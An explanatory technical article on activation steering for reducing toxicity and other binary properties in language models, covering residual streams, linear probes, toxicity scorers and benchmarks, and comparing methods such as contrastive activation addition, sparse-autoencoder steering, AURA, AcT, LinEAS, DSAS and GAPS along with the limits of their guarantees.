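# Steering language model activations to reduce toxicity and other binary properties: methods, guarantees and the contrast with correcting errors

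## What is activation steering, and what is a binary property?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal state while it runs. At one or more points in the computation, the operator adds a vector to an intermediate result, and the model continues from the altered result. The weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, stay the same, and the prompt can too. Researchers have used the technique to make text less toxic, to give a gloomy film review a cheerful ending, and to switch a model from English to Spanish. Most of these targets are binary properties, which are features that a text counts as either having or lacking.

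### One token's path through a transformer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates them one at a time. One example is Llama 3 8B, a Meta model that steering experiments often use. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that it has 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and that it represents each token by 4,096 numbers.

Suppose the model receives the prompt "I hate you because". It looks up the embedding of the last token, "because", which is a vector of 4,096 numbers learned in training. The vector then passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which uses only the token's own vector. Each part adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and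 colleagues, 2021) calls the running total, which is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far, the residual stream. A token's activation at a given layer is the value of its residual stream there.

After the last layer the model compares the activation of "because" with 128,000 stored vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product (multiply matching entries and add up), and a function called the softmax turns the 128,000 results into probabilities that sum to 1. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, and writing h₀ for the embedding, fₗ for what layer l adds and u_y for the stored vector of token y:

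hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + fₗ(hₗ₋₁, earlier tokens)

P(next token is y) ∝ exp(h₃₂ · u_y)

The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

If every layer does its work by adding a vector, the operator can add one as well. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, write the basic operation as

h′ = h + λv

where h is the original activation, v the steering vector, λ the steering strength and h′ the activation that the next layer receives. Elhage and colleagues note that information, once in the residual stream, stays there unless a later layer removes it. So a vector added at layer 15 is available to all the layers above, and attention can carry its effect over to later tokens. They also point out that no single entry of the activation has special status: one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get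 the same behaviour. There is no reason, then, to expect entry number 1,207 to hold the toxicity. A property is more likely to lie along some direction that mixes many entries, and v is a guess at that direction.

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) made such a guess by subtracting the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for the prompt "Love". Adding the resulting vector changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The formula doesn't determine the layer, the token positions or λ, so the operator still has to choose them.

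### How toxicity becomes a number

Activations are lists of numbers, so researchers rely on human judgements about language to connect them to toxicity. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, published a large set of online comments that human annotators had labelled as toxic or not. Researchers use labels like these to train a scorer, a separate classifier that takes a finished text and returns a number between 0 and 1. A cut-off, usually 0.5, turns that number into a yes or a no.

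*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024), whose method is the main example of provable steering, follows this recipe. Its scorer is a version of RoBERTa, an older language model that researchers often adapt for classification, which another group trained on the Jigsaw comments. The paper defines a property as a function that maps any string of text to a score, and its method aims to keep the score of the model's output within a chosen range.

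The best-known scorer is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw has run since 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make others leave the conversation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service and sharply criticizes it. The definition requires both rudeness and a tendency to drive people away, but the annotation scheme accepted either one alone. Perspective also scores each text without its context, so the same words get the same score whether friends or strangers exchange them. Jigsaw will shut down the service on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to exactly repeat a measurement that relied on it.

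The meaning of a score of 0.5 is disputed. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) interpret a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic, citing Jigsaw's calibration. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial mixture, half toxic and half not. If only one real comment in twenty is toxic and the scorer otherwise behaves the same, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 5% chance of toxicity, and a score of 0.9 to about 32%. This has a limited effect on comparisons of one model with and without steering, because the same scorer rates both sets of outputs. It matters much more for a claim that some percentage of a model's outputs are toxic.

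### The RealToxicityPrompts test

The usual test gives a model the beginning of a sentence and scores the continuation. Gehman and colleagues built the standard set of prompts for this. They took sentences from a large corpus of English web text, scored their toxicity with Perspective, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, since a random sample would have contained few toxic ones. They cut each sentence in half and kept the first half as the prompt, which averaged about 12 tokens. About 22,000 of the 100,000 prompts are toxic. The rest are a fairer test because they don't require a toxic continuation.

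For each prompt, the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Gehman and colleagues report the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts (the "expected maximum toxicity"), and the share of prompts for which at least one continuation reaches 0.5 (the "toxicity probability"). For GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, these were 0.51 and 0.48 on non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 0.88 on toxic ones. Both measures depend on the worst of the 25 continuations, so they can be high even when most continuations aren't toxic. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a 2.6% chance of toxicity per continuation would produce a toxicity probability of 0.48.

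Later papers change the test, so toxicity figures from different papers are rarely comparable. Turner and colleagues used random samples of 1,000 prompts. Cheng and Amo Alonso used Jigsaw comments instead of the collection. They cut the comments down to their first ten words, then kept equal numbers of prompts that the unsteered model had continued toxically and harmlessly, which left 186 prompts for Llama 3 8B.

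Toxicity scores are not fully reliable. Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgement and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents, but only 80% on 100 texts written by GPT-2. Steering experiments score machine-written text, so the lower figure is the relevant one. Scorers of this kind also tend to overrate the toxicity of harmless sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". A drop in measured toxicity could therefore come partly from fewer mentions of minorities rather than from less abuse. Scores can change between versions of Perspective too. Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring the same RealToxicityPrompts collection with a later version cut the number of prompts rated toxic by 49%.

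The same method applies to any property that a classifier can score. Cheng and Amo Alonso steer against negative sentiment, using a scorer trained on labelled tweets, and from English into Spanish, using a classifier that distinguishes twenty languages. Other groups have steered refusal (whether a model declines a request) and dishonesty. Some of these properties are more binary than others. A sentence is nearly always either Spanish or not, while toxicity comes in degrees and readers disagree about it. A cut-off at 0.5 treats a score of 0.51 the same as 0.99. Dishonesty is further complicated because a scorer that receives only the text has no access to what the model internally represents as true.

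### Linear probes and the linear representation hypothesis

A scorer needs finished text, and steering has to act before the next token exists. Researchers bridge the gap with a linear probe. They run labelled texts through the model, record the activation at some layer, and fit a vector w and a number b so that

p(h) = σ(w · h + b)

comes as close as possible to each text's label or score. The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For Llama 3 8B such a probe has 4,097 parameters, which is tiny. The points where p(h) equals 0.5 form a flat boundary through activation space, with the activations that the probe rates toxic on one side and the rest on the other, and w points straight across it.

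Adding λv to an activation h changes w · h by exactly λ(w · v), so the operator can calculate how the addition will change the probe's score before making it. The methods with provable guarantees start from this calculation.

Cheng and Amo Alonso trained a probe for every layer on the activation of each text's last token, the only position that can attend to the whole text. On held-out examples, the probes in the middle layers reached about 90% accuracy for toxicity, above 80% for sentiment and nearly 100% for language. The toxicity figure measures agreement with another classifier rather than with people, because they trained that probe to match their toxicity scorer, which its own makers had trained to match human labels.

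The success of such a simple probe is evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent properties as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a model uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false because language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute because any counterexample can be counted among the features that aren't directions. Lee and colleagues prefer that researchers make the claim about one feature at a time and specify the model, layer and dataset.

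How a property is defined affects how well a linear probe can detect it. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent were 99% accurate. The evidence that toxicity and sentiment are represented linearly is reasonably good. Probing and steering for them both work best in the middle layers, but the theoretical results cover only the last layer.

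Lee and colleagues also insist on a distinction that matters a great deal for steering. A probe may pick up a property from an activation although the later layers make no use of it. A push along w would then change the probe's score and leave the text alone. What steering needs is a direction with an effect on the output, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), following earlier work by Park and colleagues, builds this into its definition of a linearly represented binary property m:

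P(m = 1 | h + αv) > P(m = 1 | h)

Adding the vector makes the property more probable, but the inequality doesn't specify by how much. A direction can satisfy it and still leave the probability below a given threshold.

### Why steer at all?

Retraining changes a model's behaviour everywhere, takes a lot of computing power and can damage other abilities. Prompting needs little computing power, but small changes of wording can change the results a lot. Filters are less effective than one might hope. When Gehman and colleagues barred GPT-2 from using a list of swearwords and slurs, its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell only from 0.48 to 0.43. Steering requires little more computation than an addition at each chosen layer, and the operator can switch it off or change its strength from one request to the next. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*,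 recommend it where a change should be local or temporary, but warn of side effects on unrelated behaviour. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. The case for steering over a better prompt is not strong either. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found prompting better overall, with steering able to match or beat it only on the coarsest properties, which plausibly include toxic versus non-toxic. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) narrowed the gap by letting the steering strength vary from token to token, but prompting stayed ahead on complex instructions.

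### Steering and control

Cheng and Amo Alonso distinguish steering from control, two terms that the literature tends to mix up. They use "steering" for methods that push a model towards a desired outcome without a guarantee of reaching it, and "control" for methods that enforce a constraint and come with a proof that it holds.

Adding the same steering vector to every activation can shift some too little and others unnecessarily. Suppose a probe classifies an activation h as toxic when its score, w · h + b, is above 0, and the steering vector lowers that score by 2. An activation that scores 1.5 drops to −0.5 and is now classified as non-toxic. One that scores 5 drops to 3 and is still classified as toxic. One that scores −4 was already classified as non-toxic but drops to −6, which risks making the text worse. LiSeCo, Cheng and Amo Alonso's method, computes a separate shift for each activation,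 just large enough to bring its score within the chosen limits, and leaves the activation unchanged if its score is already there.

Their proof establishes where the probe's score for the activation lies after the push, but it does not cover the text. Guaranteeing that the scorer will rate the finished text as non-toxic would require a probe that returns, for every possible activation, exactly the score the finished text will get. Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that this condition is sufficient but concede that it rarely holds in practice. A guarantee can also apply to average performance. Hedström and colleagues, who steer models away from wrong answers, use a calibration set of labelled examples to choose settings so that, with at least 99% probability, steering raises accuracy on questions of the same kind. If no setting passes, they leave the model unsteered. Some individual answers can still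 get worse even when accuracy rises overall.

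## How are models steered away from toxicity without a guarantee?

Most methods for steering a model away from toxicity follow the same steps. Researchers run toxic and harmless text through the model, record the activations, and find a change that makes the toxic activations more like the harmless ones. They apply that change while the model generates text, then measure how much toxic text it still produces. The methods differ in how many examples they need, whether they change every activation in the same way, and how much they disturb ordinary text. None comes with a proof that a particular activation will end up on the non-toxic side, let alone that the text will be non-toxic.

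Papers report two different perplexities to measure how steering affects fluency. Output perplexity measures how poorly a second model predicts the text that the steered model has written, so a high value means strange output. Wikipedia perplexity measures how poorly the steered model itself predicts a fixed set of Wikipedia sentences, so a rise means that steering has made the model worse at handling ordinary text. Many papers also report accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, on which guessing earns 25%.

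### Fixed steering vectors

Activation Addition, the "Love" minus "Hate" method of Turner and colleagues, needs only two prompts. The operator pads the shorter prompt to match the longer one's token count, runs both through the model up to a chosen layer, and subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's. When the model processes the user's prompt, the operator multiplies this difference by the steering strength and adds it to the activations at the same layer, at a chosen position in the prompt. Turner and colleagues found the layer and the strength by trial, and the middle layers worked best, with a strength typically below 15.

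Activation Addition showed early on that crude arithmetic on activations can change what a model writes, but it barely detoxifies Llama 3. On 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, it lowered the average Perspective toxicity score of OPT, a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters, from 0.134 to 0.112, while output perplexity rose from 8.9 to 13.8. On Llama 3 8B, the score fell from 0.114 to 0.108 and perplexity rose from 6.3 to 6.7. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on Llama 3 8B again with a different scorer and reported that the share of toxic continuations fell from 5.80% to 5.57%, a change smaller than the variation between runs.

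One weakness is that two prompts differ in many ways besides the intended one. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages over many examples instead, so that the peculiarities of single sentences tend to cancel:

v = (mean activation of non-toxic examples) − (mean activation of toxic examples)

In-context vectors, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023 and tested on detoxification, are similar to CAA. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) describes both methods as taking the difference in activations within pairs of positive and negative demonstrations. CAA averages these differences, while in-context vectors use their principal direction, the single direction that best accounts for them. The vectors are called "in-context" because a user would otherwise put the demonstrations in the prompt.

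The effectiveness of a difference-of-means vector depends heavily on which layers the operator adds it to. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) computed CAA vectors from 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences and used the default strength of 1. Adding the vector at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, did not reduce toxicity, with 4.0% of continuations toxic before and 4.9% after. With a vector at every layer, toxicity fell to 0.8%, but Wikipedia perplexity rose from 14.8 to 23.5 and MMLU accuracy dropped from 53% to 27%, close to guessing. On DeepSeek-7B, adding vectors at every layer cut toxicity to 0.07% but raised perplexity above 1,000. Because gibberish is rarely toxic, a low toxicity rate is hard to interpret without a measure of fluency.

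The collapse probably happens because the shifts accumulate. The residual stream carries the first layer's shift to the second layer, where the operator adds another full shift, and this repeats through the last layer.

CAA needs an opposite to subtract, and some behaviours don't have an obvious one. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, wanted to steer with nothing more than a collection of texts that show the desired behaviour. The plain average of their activations makes a poor steering vector, because a model's activations don't scatter around zero. They share a large offset. Jorgensen and colleagues write the activation of example i as

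xᵢ = αᵢf + b + noiseᵢ

where f is the wanted direction, αᵢ is how strongly the example shows the behaviour, and b is the shared offset. If the noise is independent and averages to zero, the mean over many examples approaches αf + b, where α is the average of the αᵢ. The mean over a general sample of training text is roughly b, and subtracting it leaves roughly αf. In GPT-2 XL the effect is easy to see. Without the subtraction, the tokens nearest to the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories were identical ("unthinkable", "enormous", "massive"). With it, the fantasy vector pointed to "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

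Jorgensen and colleagues had GPT-2 Small continue the first halves of toxic comments. A mean-centred vector from "loving" texts written by GPT-3.5 reduced toxicity more than both the same vector without centring and the "Love" minus "Hate" vector. A vector from ordinary non-toxic comments also reduced toxicity, without making the text much more cheerful. They chose the settings for each method to minimise toxicity, so the comparison doesn't account for lost fluency. CAA needs no separate centring step, because b appears in both of its means and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

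### Finer directions: sparse autoencoders and toxicity categories

A difference of means contains everything that separates the toxic examples from the harmless ones, including swearing, anger, subject matter and sloppy spelling. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for taking such mixtures apart. It is a small network, trained on a model's activations, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

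z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

h ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training keeps most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction the feature contributes. Researchers hope each feature stands for one recognisable thing.

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, used ready-made autoencoders for GPT-2 Small (about 25,000 features per layer) and Gemma 2 2B (about 16,000). To find the toxic features, they fed in a string of profane and derogatory terms and noted which features responded most strongly or on the most tokens. They then removed the irrelevant ones by hand, leaving three to eight per layer. This search is good at finding features for swearwords but could easily miss one for veiled contempt.

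They steer the model by subtracting a toxic feature's direction from the activation, and tried strengths from 0.5 to 2.5 times the largest value the feature reached on the autoencoder's training data. The constant version subtracts the direction at every token. The per-input version also subtracts it at every token, but only if some token in the text activates the feature above a tenth of its maximum. The per-token version subtracts it only at the tokens that pass this threshold.

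Goyal and colleagues tested this on the 1,199 hardest prompts of RealToxicityPrompts, using the open-source scorer Detoxify to measure toxicity and GPT-4o-mini to judge coherence. Constant steering at layer 5 of GPT-2 Small brought toxicity close to zero at strengths of 2 and above, but nearly all the output was incoherent from 1.5 upwards. At strength 2.5, Gemma 2 2B's average toxicity score was down to 0.11, and its text was about as coherent as before. They can't say whether Gemma did better because it is larger or because its autoencoder is of a different type. The conditional versions mostly preserved GPT-2's fluency but removed less toxicity, while on Gemma they worked nearly as well as constant steering. Setting the toxic features to zero, rather than pushing them past zero, reduced the score modestly, by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma.

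Enlarging the dictionary from 16,000 to 65,000 features split the general toxicity feature into several narrower ones. Steering with the best of these left Gemma's toxicity score 0.062 higher on average than with the smaller dictionary. Subtracting the toxic features' directions together removed most of that difference. Finer features therefore help with understanding what a model represents, but an operator who wants less toxicity overall has to combine them.

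*DAPI* (Cho, Kim and Ko, 2025) splits toxicity into categories because the usual Jigsaw training set contains 8,449 obscene comments and only 478 threats, so a single toxicity direction will mostly reflect obscenity. It trains five probes on GPT-2 Large, for insults, identity hate, obscenity, threats and everything else, with a penalty that pushes the five vectors apart. The insult and obscenity vectors still have a cosine similarity of about 0.7. Before each new token, the method averages the last layer's activations over the text so far and picks the probe vector with the highest cosine similarity to that average. If that similarity is negative, it leaves the activations unchanged. Otherwise it subtracts the vector from the final activation, with a strength that depends on how much the subtraction would change the next token's probabilities.

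On the same 1,199 prompts, DAPI reduced the average Perspective score from 0.415 to 0.089, compared with 0.224 for a single toxicity vector. Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 18.8, against 20.1 for the single vector. This is a good fluency result, but Wikipedia articles seldom trigger DAPI, so it is mainly evidence that DAPI leaves neutral text alone, and much weaker evidence of how well the model writes while being steered. The adjustable strength was close to fixed in practice, averaging 16.8 where the fixed version used 17. The results also come from GPT-2, which is very different from current models.

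In 2026 the search for toxic directions moved on from comparing activations to asking which changes would affect the output. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, let a model continue 2,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxicity. They then masked one token at a time and marked a token as toxic if the continuation's score dropped enough without it. For each toxic token y they computed the gradient of log P(y) with respect to the last layer's activation, meaning the direction in which a small push would make y most likely to appear. They kept the k directions that capture most of these gradients. If P is the projection onto those directions, the steered activation is

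h′ = h − βPh

with β between 0 and 1. Applied to Mistral-7B, this cut toxicity by 38%, and on a fine-tuned version of the same model by 34%.

In the earlier notation for the output step, the gradient is u_y minus the probability-weighted average of all tokens' stored vectors. The method therefore weakens whatever distinguishes toxic words from their likely alternatives, so it acts something like a soft ban on words that takes context into account. Singh and colleagues prove that an activation at right angles to all k directions passes through unchanged, as do its next-token probabilities. The proof is correct but covers few real cases, because an activation with thousands of entries will hardly ever be exactly at right angles to all of them. It also concerns only the preservation of harmless text and gives no bound on the toxicity that remains.

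### AURA: turning down the neurons that detect toxicity

All the methods so far add or subtract a direction. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Apple, introduces AURA, which instead multiplies the values of individual neurons. A neuron here is a single output of a linear layer outside the attention parts of the model.

The data are 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw. For each sentence, Suau and colleagues record a neuron's highest response to any token, and then ask how good a toxicity detector the neuron would make by itself. Their measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence gets a higher response than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A useless detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AURA multiplies the output of every neuron that scores above 0.5 by

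α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half of its output, and a perfect detector keeps none. The method has no strength parameter to tune. The operator can build the scaling factors into the weights by multiplying each neuron's row of the weight matrix by its factor, so the model runs as fast as before.

In MPT-7B, graded damping raised perplexity far less than setting neurons to zero. When Suau and colleagues zeroed all neurons scoring above 0.5, Wikipedia perplexity rose above 1,000. AURA changed the same neurons but raised perplexity by only 0.34, while cutting toxicity 1.8-fold. In the best-known result, AURA cut Mistral-7B's RealToxicityPrompts score 2.2-fold, from 0.380 to 0.173, and raised Wikipedia perplexity by 0.72, from 6.24 to 6.96. The reduction was 3.2-fold on non-toxic prompts and 1.5-fold on toxic ones. Human raters also found continuations under AURA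 about half as toxic on average across models.

Mistral-7B is an odd model to highlight, though, because a cruder method beat AURA on it. Silencing a carefully chosen number of the best detectors cut toxicity 3.7-fold and raised perplexity by only 0.54. But that number has to be searched for separately in each model, and on five of the seven models the cruder method cut toxicity at most 1.1-fold at an acceptable perplexity. AURA worked reasonably well on all seven without tuning.

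AURA also combines well with prompting. On an instruction-following version of Falcon-7B, prompts that asked for harmless text reduced toxicity 1.28-fold alone and 2.35-fold with AURA. When the prompts asked for toxic text, AURA still halved toxicity on average. It failed against a few prompts that told the model to be unethical and foolish. Suau and colleagues attribute this to the Jigsaw sentences, which contain plenty of abuse but not necessarily those ideas. Every method that learns from examples is similarly limited by what the examples contain.

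### Transport maps: AcT and LinEAS

Adding a vector shifts all activations by the same amount and leaves their spread unchanged, so it can't make toxic activations match harmless ones if their spreads differ. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues found that the spreads differ in Gemma 2 2B. Their method, Activation Transport (AcT), adjusts the spread as well as the average.

AcT treats each entry of the activation separately. Take the values of one entry on n toxic sentences and on n non-toxic ones, averaging over the tokens of each sentence. Sort both lists and pair them by rank, lowest with lowest and highest with highest. Then fit a straight line through the pairs by least squares:

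T(a) = ωa + β

If the toxic values are 2, 4 and 6 and the non-toxic ones are 1, 2 and 3, the line is T(a) = a/2, which maps the toxic values exactly onto the non-toxic ones. Adding the difference of means, −2, would give 0, 2 and 4, which is too low at one end and too high at the other. The pairing by rank comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement.

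AcT fits its maps one layer after another. It first fits the lines for the lowest layer, then runs the sentences through the model again with those lines in place before fitting the next, so each layer corrects only what the earlier ones have left. For detoxification it also ignores any value outside the range that it saw among the toxic examples, since the line is least reliable there. The strength λ runs from 0 to 1 and blends the old value with the new one:

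a′ = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

In the AcT paper, Rodríguez and colleagues tested several methods on the same 1,000 prompts. For each method, they report the best strength and layer type among those that raised Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1. Inference-time intervention (ITI) adds a vector perpendicular to a linear probe's boundary.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, toxic continuations | Gemma 2 2B, Wikipedia perplexity | Llama 3 8B, toxic continuations | Llama 3 8B, Wikipedia perplexity |
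|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17% | 13.98 | 5.80% | 9.06 |
| Activation Addition | 3.96% | 14.69 | 5.57% | 9.71 |
| AURA | 2.12% | 14.18 | 1.90% | 9.52 |
| ITI | 0.74% | 14.90 | 1.60% | 9.48 |
| Difference of means | 0.54% | 14.21 | 1.38% | 9.56 |
| AcT | 0.56% | 14.79 | 1.35% | 9.56 |

AcT reduced toxicity 7.5-fold on Gemma and 4.3-fold on Llama, while MMLU accuracy fell by 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points. In the row above, ω is fixed at 1, which reduces the blending formula to a + λ(m_b − m_a), where m_a and m_b are the toxic and non-toxic means. This is ordinary difference-of-means steering, and it did just as well. At least for toxicity, then, the correction for spread that motivates AcT made no measurable difference. The reduction probably comes from the rest of the procedure, especially fitting the layers in sequence, which prevents the pile-up that ruined CAA. The spread mattered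 more when the task was to make a model write about a given concept. There AcT worked best at λ = 1, as the theory predicts, while the difference of means needed a λ of about 2.5.

The measured reduction also depends on which model judges toxicity. When Llama 3 8B Instruct judged the same continuations, AcT reduced the share of toxic text on Gemma from 13.4% to 4.1%, about 3.2-fold, compared with 7.5-fold under the toxicity classifier. On Llama, the reduction was about 2.2-fold, compared with 4.3-fold under the classifier.

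LinEAS keeps AcT's straight lines but learns the lines for all layers together. It runs toxic sentences through the model with the current lines in place and non-toxic sentences through the untouched model. At every layer, it sorts and pairs the values of each entry as before, then adds up the squared gaps. The total over all layers is the loss, which gradient descent reduces by adjusting the lines. Fitting a line at layer 3 therefore takes into account its effect at layer 20. Fitting takes longer than with AcT, at 564 seconds against 16 in one comparison.

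LinEAS has the advantage of needing very few examples. In the LinEAS paper, Rodríguez and colleagues gave each method 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. On Gemma 2 2B, LinEAS reduced the share of toxic continuations 5.5-fold, from 4.00% to 0.73%, while Wikipedia perplexity rose from 14.79 to 15.46 and MMLU accuracy fell from 53.0% to 52.2%. AcT reached 1.60% with the same data. The underlying counts are small, with LinEAS reducing toxic continuations from 40 to about seven out of 1,000. On TET, a harder set of 2,546 prompts written to elicit toxicity, the reduction on Gemma was 3.3-fold. Results on other models were weaker. Toxicity roughly halved on Qwen-7B, and LinEAS and AcT performed about equally on DeepSeek-7B.

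The same paper also compared LinEAS with prompting and fine-tuning. Telling the models to continue "in a non-toxic way" increased toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts in three of the four models. Fine-tuning with the toxicity classifier as the reward did about as well as LinEAS on Gemma and clearly better on Qwen-7B (1.3% toxic against 1.9%). However, fine-tuning took ten times as long and had the advantage of training on the same classifier that scored the results.

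LinEAS can also learn to leave most entries unchanged, through a penalty on every line that differs from T(a) = a. On Qwen-7B, changing about 1% of the entries reduced toxicity as much as changing all of them, and both perplexity and MMLU improved. Most of the changes a dense steering vector makes to an activation may therefore be unnecessary.

### Gates: DSAS and GAPS

AcT and LinEAS apply the same linear maps to all text, whether or not it is toxic. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) introduces DSAS, which adds a gate to an existing steering method so that harmless tokens pass through almost unchanged. DSAS uses three sets of sentences: toxic ones to steer away from, non-toxic ones to steer towards, and control sentences that should stay as they are. For detoxification, each set has 32 sentences.

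At each layer they average the activations over the tokens of each sentence, compress the averages to five numbers to avoid fitting noise, and train a linear probe to tell toxic sentences from control sentences. When the model runs, the probe's output g(h), between 0 and 1, sets how much of the steering each token receives:

h′ = (1 − g(h))h + g(h)T(h)

T can be a CAA shift, ITI or a LinEAS map. The probe is trained on whole sentences because nobody has labelled which tokens make a sentence toxic. If the probe learns nothing, its output stays near 0.5 and every token gets about half the steering.

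Stronger steering nearly always reduces toxicity but does more damage to the model, so Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compare methods under fixed limits: Wikipedia perplexity may rise by at most 5%, and MMLU accuracy may fall by at most 3%. Within these limits, CAA alone lowered the toxicity of Qwen 2.5 7B on the TET prompts from 29.4% to 14.2%, and CAA with DSAS lowered it to 9.8%. On Gemma 2 2B, LinEAS lowered toxicity from 18.5% to 6.5% alone and to 2.3% with DSAS. Adding DSAS improved all nine combinations of three models and three steering methods. CAA did far better here than in the LinEAS paper because Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tuned its strength and applied it to the attention outputs. Both papers tested Gemma 2 2B on TET with the same classifier, yet the unsteered model was 13.4% toxic in the LinEAS paper and 18.5% in this one.

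At the same strength, the gate slightly weakens the reduction in toxicity, because toxic tokens with a gate value below 1 get less than the full push. It helps because the operator can then raise the strength without ruining other text. One trial steered the model away from bananas instead of toxicity. Given only the words "Once upon a time", the model under ungated CAA drifted into computer code, while the gated version at twice the strength began a story about an old man with many children. On a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, the gated version avoided bananas but wrote that the monkey lived in a text file. DSAS is much better at sparing harmless text than at helping the model write well about the forbidden subject.

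DSAS scales the whole vector up or down. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) also chooses which entries of the activation to change. It computes a difference of means v and multiplies each entry of v by two further gates, each either 0 or 1.

The separability gate is fixed in advance. It keeps an entry only if its values differ reliably between toxic and non-toxic examples, as judged by the AUROC that AURA also uses. An entry with no information about toxicity has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and chance variation around that has the standard deviation

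σ₀ = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12n₁n₂))

for n₁ toxic and n₂ non-toxic examples. The gate demands a distance of more than 7σ₀ from 0.5. With 700 examples of each, that means an AUROC below about 0.39 or above 0.61.

The posterior gate depends on the current token. For each entry, Fereidouni and colleagues fit one bell curve to its values in the toxic examples and another to its values in the non-toxic ones. The gate opens only if the entry's current value is more probable under the toxic curve. An entry that already looks harmless is left unchanged, because pushing it further can't make the text less toxic but can move the activation to values that never arose in training.

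On Gemma 3 4B, under the same kind of budget, DSAS alone reduced the share of toxic continuations from 6.52% to 3.52%, and DSAS with both GAPS gates reduced it to 0.48%. Wikipedia perplexity rose from 16.1 to 16.5. Most of the gain came from the posterior gate, since DSAS with only that gate reached 1.26%. On Qwen 3 1.7B, the toxic share fell from 6.42% to 4.06% with DSAS and 2.32% with both gates, but DSAS with only the posterior gate did better, at 1.86%. Each figure is the best from a sweep over strengths, so anyone who must choose the strength in advance should expect a somewhat smaller reduction. The posterior gate also treats toxic and harmless contexts as equally likely. Toxic contexts are much rarer in ordinary use, so the gate will open more often than it should.

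Overlapping groups of researchers at Apple developed AURA, AcT, LinEAS and DSAS, and also ran most of the head-to-head tests. Fereidouni and colleagues, at the University of Kentucky and Dalhousie University, provide a valuable outside check with their GAPS experiments. They likewise found that DSAS preserves fluency better than ungated steering at the same level of toxicity.

### What remains unproved, and why one strength doesn't suit every activation

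The evidence for all these methods consists of averages over test prompts. A drop from 4.00% to 0.73% on 1,000 prompts is good evidence about similar prompts, but it gives no bound for any single prompt, including one that an adversary picks to make the method fail.

Optimal transport rests on a theorem, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that AcT or LinEAS will remove toxicity. Under that theorem, pairing values by rank moves one distribution of a single number exactly onto another. AcT and LinEAS replace this exact map with a straight line, estimate it from between 32 and a few hundred sentences, and treat each entry of the activation separately. Even a perfect match in every entry would not be enough. Suppose two entries tend to be high together in toxic text, and in harmless text are high equally often but at different times. Each entry then has the same distribution in both kinds of text,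 so the maps change nothing, and the combination that signals toxicity remains. AcT also fits its lines to sentence averages but applies them to single tokens. Finally, even a good match between distributions describes only the whole population of activations and doesn't determine where any one of them will land.

A more basic problem is that a fixed steering vector lowers every activation's probe score by the same amount, c. Tuning λ doesn't solve this, because a c large enough to move the most toxic activation off the toxic side moves the harmless ones just as far, while a smaller c leaves the most toxic ones where they shouldn't be.

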